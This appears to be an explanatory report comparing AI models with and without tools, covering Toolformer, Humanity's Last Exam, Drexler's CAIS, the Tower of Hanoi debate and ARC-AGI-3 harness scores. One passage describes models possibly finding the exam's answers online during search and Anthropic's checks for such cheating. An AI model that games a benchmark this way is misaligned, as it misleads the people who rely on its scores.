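- *w* is a weight, which falls from 1/3 for the next token to 1/15 for the fifth and is zero after that. The result therefore has to help almost at once.

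Write *L*⁺ for the loss with the call and its result, and *L*⁻ for the loss without the result, taking whichever is lower of the loss with the call alone and the loss with nothing. The call stays if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a margin that the researchers set for each tool.

In one of the paper's sample sentences, 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose, with invented numbers and all the weight on one token, that the model gives "29" a probability of 5% with no call, 6% with a call that divides 400 by 1,400 but returns nothing, and 60% with the calculator's answer. The losses are 3.00, 2.81 and 0.51, and the difference is 2.81 − 0.51 = 2.30. With τ = 1, the call stays. If the answer had raised the probability only to 12%, the difference would have been 0.69 and the call would have been removed. A margin of 1 means the result must make the next few tokens about 2.7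 times as probable, on a weighted average.

The filter does not test whether a call makes sense. For a web page that invited readers to "catch this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a passage about a hit song from 1971, and the passage still reduced the loss by 0.92. Useful calls were also scarce. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model got 40.4% right with its tools and 14.8% with tool calls disabled. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, got 14.0% without tools. The original GPT-J got 7.5%, or 9.6% after further training on the same documents without tool calls. Learning to use a calculator seems to have improved the model's own arithmetic by about 5 points.

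Toolformer also showed some sign of calling tools selectively, for questions it would have done badly on without them. On one test of missing facts, it called a tool for 40% of the questions at its normal setting. It answered 44% of the others correctly, compared with 35% across the whole test when it had no tools. This selectivity disappeared when the researchers made the model readier to call tools, as they did for their main results. It then called a tool for 98% of the questions and answered only 22.5% of the rest correctly.

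Toolformer could make only one call per question and could not pass one tool's output to another. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a whole task, calling tools as it goes, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. In April 2025, OpenAI described training its o3 model to use tools this way. Because the reward can depend on the final result, this method can teach long chains of calls. Companies publish few details, however, of how they train their newest models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's claims that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is better at checking its own work and at handing work to subagents (other running models that each take part of a job) without being told to. According to the article, developers should remove the checking instructions they wrote for earlier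 models because these make Opus 5 check too much.

### The same exam with and without tools

Tools still raise scores, but a strong model may depend on them less. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarizes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Its score without tools was nearly nine-tenths of its score with them, compared with little more than a third for Toolformer on ASDiv.

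LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists V4-Pro-0813, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. DeepSeek reported both scores. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore 14.1 points without tools but only 4.7 with them, so the scores with tools hide most of the difference between the models working alone. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek did not say which tools it used. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* also warns that people often mix results from the full exam with results from its text-only questions, and notes that the exam's official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools.

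In the run with tools, the harness also condensed the model's earlier text every 50,000 tokens, which let the model work through up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9-point gain could come from this larger token budget rather than from search and code.

A model that can search may also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 check the transcripts for cheating. In its system card for Opus 4.6 itself, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more cases. Any undetected cases would still count as knowledge or reasoning in the published score.

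### The case for the coordinator

If a composite system is general, its generality most plausibly lies in the model that coordinates the others. A captioning model writes captions whatever the user is trying to achieve. The coordinator has to work out what the user wants, divide the problem, choose a tool for each part, notice bad results and combine the good ones, all for requests that nobody prepared it for.

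HuggingGPT's results give this argument some support. All three controllers had access to the same kinds of specialist, yet the share of requests resolved rose from 7% with Alpaca to 63% with GPT-3.5. Similarly, when Schick and colleagues applied their method to smaller models, most tools made little difference to the scores of those with fewer than about 775 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

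Both results show that a composite system needs a good coordinator, but not that the coordinator has the abilities of the parts it directs. Similarly, a hospital will cure more patients if its receptionist sends them to the right wards, but this doesn't give the receptionist a surgeon's skills.

HuggingGPT's controller also did less than the coordinator argument requires. Download counts narrowed the choice of models, and the harness passed results from one job to the next. The controller did have to handle bad results, but that is hard to separate from ability in the relevant field. ChatGPT could detect the conflict between "tiger" and "zebra" because it had some knowledge of animals. If both models had called the animal a zebra, it would have needed access to the picture to detect a mistake. A coordinator that could catch errors in every field would need much of the knowledge it was supposed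 to get from the specialist models. On this view, the coordinator argument works best for a model that is already broadly capable without tools, and tools then extend that generality.

### The limits of a tool library

The main objection to counting such systems as general is that they can do only what their tools allow. HuggingGPT supported 24 types of task, including translation, image classification and speech recognition. The controller was instructed to choose only from that list, and to return an empty plan if it could not interpret a request as a set of these tasks. Predicting a protein's shape was not on the list. A better controller could have recognized that this task needed a protein model, but would still have had no such model to use.

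The system could do more than its 24 types of task because it could combine tools. There are 24 + 24² + 24³ = 14,424 possible sequences of up to three steps, though many make no sense. A user could have a photograph described and the description read aloud without anyone having built a program to do both, but no sequence of these steps could predict a protein's structure. Adding tools also makes planning harder, because Shen and colleagues observed that planning becomes more difficult as the range of tasks grows.

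The objection is much weaker when the coordinator can make new tools. A programming language is one item in the library, but a model that can write programs can use it to make a calculator, a route planner or a simulator when needed. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools while working on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and a short program can solve some puzzles that a model fails to work through in words. But some tools need more than code. An animal classifier needs labelled pictures and time to train, and a new laboratory instrument needs someone to build it. The test of generality is then whether the whole system can obtain an ability it lacks, and how much time and other resources it needs to do so.

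### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed defining general intelligence this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats it as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He reasons that a software capability is a service that some program can provide, such as translation or aircraft design, so general AI is a service that develops other services. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

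On this account no single program has to be general. One service might interpret a client's request, while others design, build, test and criticize a system and improve it after feedback. Coordination is a service too, and different programs can provide it for different jobs. A program that translates documents doesn't need to be able to design translation programs. Drexler's reasons were partly about safety. He thought a collection of services with limited tasks would be easier to control than one powerful agent that rewrites itself, and would leave little reason to build such an agent.

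He answers the tool-library objection by imagining software that represents each task and each service as a point in a mathematical space, where a task lies close to the services that suit it. The software would look for tools among the services nearest the task, which would be a better guide than the number of downloads. If no service is close to a new task, a training service produces one. If that fails, a research service that is slower and uses more resources looks for new designs and training methods. HuggingGPT had only a stock of existing services and no way to fill gaps in it.

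Critics dispute the claim that such an agent would offer little extra value. Someone who simply wants money might pay a great deal for a system that could pursue it by any means, for months, with hardly any supervision. With a catalogue of services, the customer would still have to decide what to do next. The popularity of products that take on long tasks and delegate parts of them suggests that there is demand for such systems.

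CAIS also has problems as a definition of AGI. Drexler expected people to keep guiding the development of services, and in 2019 he thought fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. If people choose which services to build and supply the new ideas, part of the generality comes from them, as it does from the workers on Mechanical Turk. CAIS would fit badly with Metaculus's requirement of a unified system. A pool of services that needs a month of training for each new task could count as general for Drexler but do poorly on a definition based on efficient learning.

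The technology also took a different path. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and GPT-2's successors combined translation, programming and conversation in a single network. Drexler allowed for broad services but did not think that generality depended on them. The systems of 2026 combine a very broad central model with narrower services. This weakens CAIS as a forecast of how developers would build AI, but it does not refute the claim that a distributed system could be general.

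### LeCun and colleagues on specialization

A more recent paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), argues that generality is the wrong goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and their colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that even people have general intelligence. They think evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people overlook other tasks because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. He is good at chess for a human, but ordinary computers can beat him easily.

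They reject the existing definitions of AGI as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to assess. These labels are rather loose. Their table includes the sentence from OpenAI's Charter twice, and they find a different fault with it each time. One entry credits the sentence to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it.

The case for specialization rests partly on limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy *E* equally among *n* tasks, each gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The case also rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. On this view, a protein-folding specialist should outperform a system that also has to fold laundry.

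Neither point rules out the broad systems that developers are building. The division by *n* assumes that the tasks share nothing, but a model that learns to read can use that ability in law, medicine and programming. The theorem gives all problems equal weight, including those with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve. Legg and Hutter's formula, one of the definitions the paper calls unachievable, gives simple environments more weight and produces a score without requiring success in every environment.

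Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but can hurt when they compete. They add that a broad system might match the specialists if it developed specialized parts of its own. This makes their thesis hard to test, because a single network that did well at everything could also be counted as evidence for specialization.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Testers would measure how fast it acquires new skills. That standard is higher than most definitions of AGI, but it shares some of their problems. Someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure the speed of learning, and the paper doesn't define what makes a task useful.

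The proposal accommodates systems with tools more than its title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems with carefully engineered coordination. HuggingGPT was a crude attempt at this. Their measure would credit such a system for acquiring a new skill quickly, but it leaves open whether adding a ready-made specialist, which could take only as long as downloading a file, counts as learning.

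Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to LeCun's view of human intelligence in December 2025, before the paper appeared. They accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. They argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

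Both sides can be right, since one describes what people could do without limits and the other describes what they can do with them. But the comparison with a Turing machine supports the case for tools. Alan Turing's imaginary computer has a finite control unit and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A brain has a finite memory, so a person would need a supply of paper to follow an arbitrarily long computation. If people count as general in Hassabis's sense, it is partly because they can use external tools such as paper.

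## The Tower of Hanoi tests: the same puzzle with and without code

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that can take thousands of moves to solve, though its method can be explained in three sentences, so someone can know exactly how to solve a large tower and still fail. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models failed at about eight disks, and took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning. Critics soon replied that the same models could solve much larger towers by writing a program.

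### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before she can move the largest disk, the player has to get the other *n* − 1 disks onto the middle peg. She then moves the largest disk to the third peg, and moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. Moving *n* − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the smallest number of moves, *M*(*n*), follows the rule

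*M*(*n*) = 2 · *M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1.

The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

A program can use the same reasoning in a few lines, by calling itself for *n* − 1 disks, making one move, and calling itself again. Any single move is also easy to work out using a rule that *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies to models in one of its tests. The player writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves.

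### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers on a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless her own agent is there too. In Blocks World, which also appears in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, the player restacks blocks. Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to standard mathematics tests because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and because the answers to published tests may be in the models' training data.

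The researchers concentrated on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed no tools. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move counted as a failure.

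Claude solved nearly all the five-disk towers, which need 31 moves. It solved a little under 80% of the seven-disk towers and almost none with eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the towers grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse the chains shortened, although most of the token budget was unused.

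The failed answers usually went wrong early. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 100 of 1,023. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it made more than 100 correct moves with ten, which would be odd if it used the same method for both.

The researchers then put pseudocode for the recursive method into the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The result was the same for Checker Jumping. Failure to discover the method therefore does not fully explain the collapse.

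### One slip in a thousand

Even a very reliable worker will probably fail at a task that allows no mistakes over a thousand steps. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution to the *n*-disk puzzle is *p*^(2^*n* − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
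| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

To solve the ten-disk puzzle nine times out of ten, the model would need to get 99.99% of its moves right. A correct recursive program makes no such errors, because a computer carries out the thousandth instruction as reliably as the first. A model can know exactly how to solve the ten-disk puzzle and still fail, because it must also carry out a long sequence of moves without error.

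But the calculation doesn't fully explain Apple's results. One more disk doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the success rate. Claude's rate of nearly 80% at seven disks should have fallen to about 64% at eight, but it fell almost to zero. Either the error rate rises as an answer gets longer, or the models do something different on larger towers, such as giving up.

Another kind of puzzle also provides evidence that the error rate rises. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, had models rearrange a list of items through an exact series of steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 78% right at 10 steps. With a constant error rate, it would have got about 47% right at 30 steps, but it got 34%. Their fitted values for GPT-4o correspond to an error rate that starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. Guo, Wu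 and Yiu suggest that the network has more trouble identifying the current state of the puzzle as its own earlier text accumulates, though they did not measure most of the effect that this explanation requires.

### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) gives the other explanation, that the models gave up, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, over the 64,000 limit. Apple's original experiment went up to 20 disks, so Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could not have written out the longest solutions even if they had known every move. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper.

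That doesn't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, which Lawsen concedes came well before the limit. The comment's explanation is that the models chose to stop. When someone else tried to repeat the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Such answers shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. But Apple's simulator typically found a wrong move near move 100 of a ten-disk solution, after only about 1,000 tokens, and a wrong move is different from a decision to stop.

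Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat for three, and that Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. The revised paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so correcting the mistake removes some of their data but not the early failures.

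Lawsen also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact score and admits to running too few trials for a proper statistical sample. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) likewise attributed Apple's results to an "agentic gap", whereas Apple attributed them to a limit on reasoning.

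Apple's researchers deliberately excluded tools. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the students understand the method. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so the researchers believed they would learn nothing about a model's reasoning from a correct program.

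### The same models with an interpreter

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) made the comparison more systematically, using versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models with and without long reasoning. Each model tried each puzzle size five times under four conditions: answering directly, writing Python code that an ordinary interpreter ran, writing code and then working through it without an interpreter, and answering in up to five rounds while keeping notes on a scratchpad. DeepSeek-R1 got these results on the Tower of Hanoi.

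| Condition | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Code, run by an interpreter | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Code, worked through by the model | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Scratchpad | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

The difference between the two code conditions is the clearest evidence that a model can know a method and still fail to execute it. In both, the model had to write the method as code, but at nine disks or more only the interpreter could carry it out. The weaker Qwen 3 solved one five-disk tower out of five when it answered directly, but all five 13-disk towers with the interpreter. Lack of space can't explain the failures at nine disks, because Lawsen estimates that the nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens, and the extra room in the scratchpad didn't help the models.

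Running code did not help with every puzzle. No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour under any condition, although the three-checker version needs only 15 moves. An interpreter helps a model that can write the right program, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard beginner's programming exercise.

The paper's River Crossing result also looks wrong. With code, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4 out of 5 at every size from 3 to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but the puzzle has no solution with those boats once there are six or more pairs. Unless they changed the boat without reporting it, their checker must have accepted illegal crossings. This problem affects the claim that tools also solved River Crossing, but not the Tower of Hanoi results.

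### A million moves without an error

A model can also complete a long solution without code if other software breaks up the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a 20-disk tower. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and made a fresh call to it for every move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

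For each move, MAKER collected answers from separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If each call is 99.9% accurate, requiring a two-vote lead reduces errors to about one move in a million, and requiring a three-vote lead reduces them to about one in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of a perfect solution is effectively zero without voting, about 35% with a two-vote lead, and about 99.9% with a three-vote lead.

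This works only if the calls don't all make the same mistake. Unusually long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. MAKER discarded both kinds. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without an error.

The error rate for single moves stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. This suggests that Apple's models had trouble with the length of their own answers, not with large towers as such. The recursive method in Apple's prompt also requires a model to keep track of the unfinished parts of the job, while each call in MAKER needed only the current position of the disks.

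Each call to gpt-4.1-mini worked out one move, without writing a program or getting the move from one. The composite system executed a million moves this way, but the model did not solve the tower unaided. People had decided in advance to split the work into single moves, and the harness stored the position, passed it from call to call, counted the votes and discarded suspicious answers.

### Unaided models in 2026

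Guo and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of models with and without tools, though they did not test the Tower of Hanoi. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 exact steps. On their main set of puzzles, the models scored between 17% and 42% using chain of thought alone and between 76% and 94% with tools. Further training on worked solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the limit comes from the networks' design. One researcher is affiliated with two AI companies that may benefit from demand for systems with tools, though the researchers say the companies played no part in the study.

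The range of 19 to 31 steps depends on the puzzle and the model, so it isn't a general limit on language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most seven-disk towers, which take 127 moves. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Apple's test with the strongest models of late 2026. Scores without tools on Humanity's Last Exam can't substitute for one, because that exam's questions are difficult but have short answers, so it doesn't test whether a model can write out a very long answer to an easy question.

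Some newer tests also shorten the task. *A model of errors in transformers* asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk tower, with the disks' labels shuffled. One prompt in *LEAD* (2026) starts the model from an intermediate position and tells it not to solve the whole puzzle. These designs are better for finding out why errors happen, but they can't show whether the point of collapse has moved.

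### Marcus on hybrid methods

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he argues that they confirm his claim since 1998 that neural networks become unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He adds that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. Willison thought Apple's paper got far more attention than it deserved.

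Marcus also concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. He doesn't think this excuses the models, because he wants AGI to combine human adaptiveness with the "brute force and reliability" of computers. People invented calculators because they are bad at long, tedious computations, and he doesn't want an AGI that shares this weakness.

On this view, a language model that writes Python is a hybrid. The neural network interprets the problem, and what Marcus calls "outside symbolic code" does the exact computation by following explicit rules. He considers this the best case for language models but warns that even the code is not reliable. Song and colleagues' results fit both points, with perfect scores on the Tower of Hanoi and none on Checker Jumping.

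But Marcus's standard also weakens his use of Apple's study. If AGI should combine a flexible learner with conventional computation, a test that bans conventional computation examines only one part of the system he has in mind. It can show that the language model alone is not enough, which he already believes. Finding out whether the combination is good enough requires tests that let the model run code.

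### What each side may conclude

Apple's side can reasonably conclude that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure by themselves, even when given the procedure. This matters in practice because many long jobs, such as applying a policy to hundreds of letters, can't be reduced to a short program. The results don't show that the models failed to understand the procedure.

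The critics may conclude that a model which writes a correct program has grasped the procedure in at least one useful sense, since the program works for any number of disks. But Song and colleagues' results show that the model often could not carry out the procedure unaided. A correct program for a famous puzzle also isn't strong evidence of reasoning, because the model may have memorized it. *From Proof to Program* (2025) also found that tools raised models' final performance by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the models' written reasoning became shallower. An unfamiliar puzzle, or a familiar one with a changed rule, would better test whether the model can work out a method.

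People would also need paper to get through a thousand moves. A wooden tower would help even more, because the disks show the current position and the player only has to choose the next move. MAKER also gave its model the current position. The models Apple tested had to keep track of it through their own text, so the closest human equivalent would be dictating 1,023 moves without seeing the tower. Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people, but few would probably finish without a mistake.

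## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

A harness can raise a model's score just by letting the model remember more between steps, without giving it a calculator or an interpreter. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published the model's results on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's president suggested that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI.

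### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, set out the theory behind its benchmarks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He proposed judging general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs a particular task. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten hands and the other in ten thousand. The faster learner is more intelligent under Chollet's definition, but the two are equal under one based on performance.

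The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, uses this idea in its working definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. A few dozen games can't test "any skill", so the benchmark mainly tests efficiency.

ARC Prize chose to measure efficiency in actions, meaning moves that affect the game, rather than in time, data, computing power or risk. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can think for an hour before each move without losing points. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are similar, but a player can also use fewer actions by planning better once she knows the rules.

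### The games and the score

The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 uses games with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to discover that ghosts can hold switches open. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that general knowledge would help little.

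ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

ARC Prize set a human standard by paying 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solved them all.

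For each level *l*, the baseline *h*(*l*) is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the model completes the level in *a*(*l*) actions, its score for that level is

*S*(*l*) = min((*h*(*l*) / *a*(*l*))², 1.15).

A model that takes 100 actions where people took 10 gets 1%. A model that beats the baseline can get up to 115%. (The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's explanation gives 115% as the limit.) The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

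*E* = Σ *l* · *S*(*l*) / Σ *l*.

Levels the model didn't complete count as zero, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A model that completes the first three levels in twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or about 7%, although it has finished half the levels. So a model can have learned something despite a low score. Still, when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%.

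### Why ARC Prize allowed no help

For its official scores, ARC Prize told every model that it was playing a game and should win, carried the text of each reply forward to the next turn, and supplied no tools. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence without including the human intelligence that went into designing a harness for these particular games. It showed how misleading a harness can be by releasing one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

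ARC Prize also hired researchers to build more general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game is among the three it names as the researchers' targets. If that list is complete, the harness helped with one unfamiliar game and failed with another, which supports a weaker conclusion than the foundation's.

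The ban on tools covers only what ARC Prize supplies. The foundation concedes that a model could be using tools on its developer's servers, where outsiders can't check. It also expects good ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models, as happened with chain of thought, which outside researchers first used by prompting and OpenAI later built into o1.

### Two settings in July

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The previous record was 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize credited the jump to better reasoning.

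OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) attributed much of Sol's poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private chain of thought after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids.

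OpenAI changed two settings. It kept Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it condensed old messages instead of dropping them, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the human tests that the average tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's result put Sol ahead of Opus 5, but the two results aren't comparable because Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games and without the two settings. With the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so the choice of games alone can make a large difference. This fits the benchmark's paper, which describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

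Chollet mostly accepted OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

### What each harness keeps

By September, ARC Prize was testing models in both ways. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

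| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the model chooses to keep | carried through the whole game | carried as part of the conversation |
| Private reasoning | discarded after each action | kept, in a form ARC Prize can't read |
| Older parts of a long conversation | dropped | condensed |
| Code interpreter | none | none |

ARC Prize says what the Standard harness carries forward, but not what it discards. The entries for what it discards come from OpenAI's account of the official harness in July, so they may be wrong if ARC Prize had changed it since.

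The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
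| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. If that setting removes all hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come mainly from how it handled the conversation. Astra could still have written out its steps in its visible replies. ARC Prize does not explain the result.

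Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Astra was also cheaper to run with the adapter at every effort level. When it solved a game both with and without the adapter at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning has to keep interpreting the game from the beginning.

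At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. The claim that Astra learns as efficiently as people therefore depends on measuring efficiency by actions rather than cost.

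### Memory without code, and memory with it

Neither harness let Astra run programs, so the difference between its two scores came from memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from the Duke researchers that adds a complete record of the game and a code interpreter.

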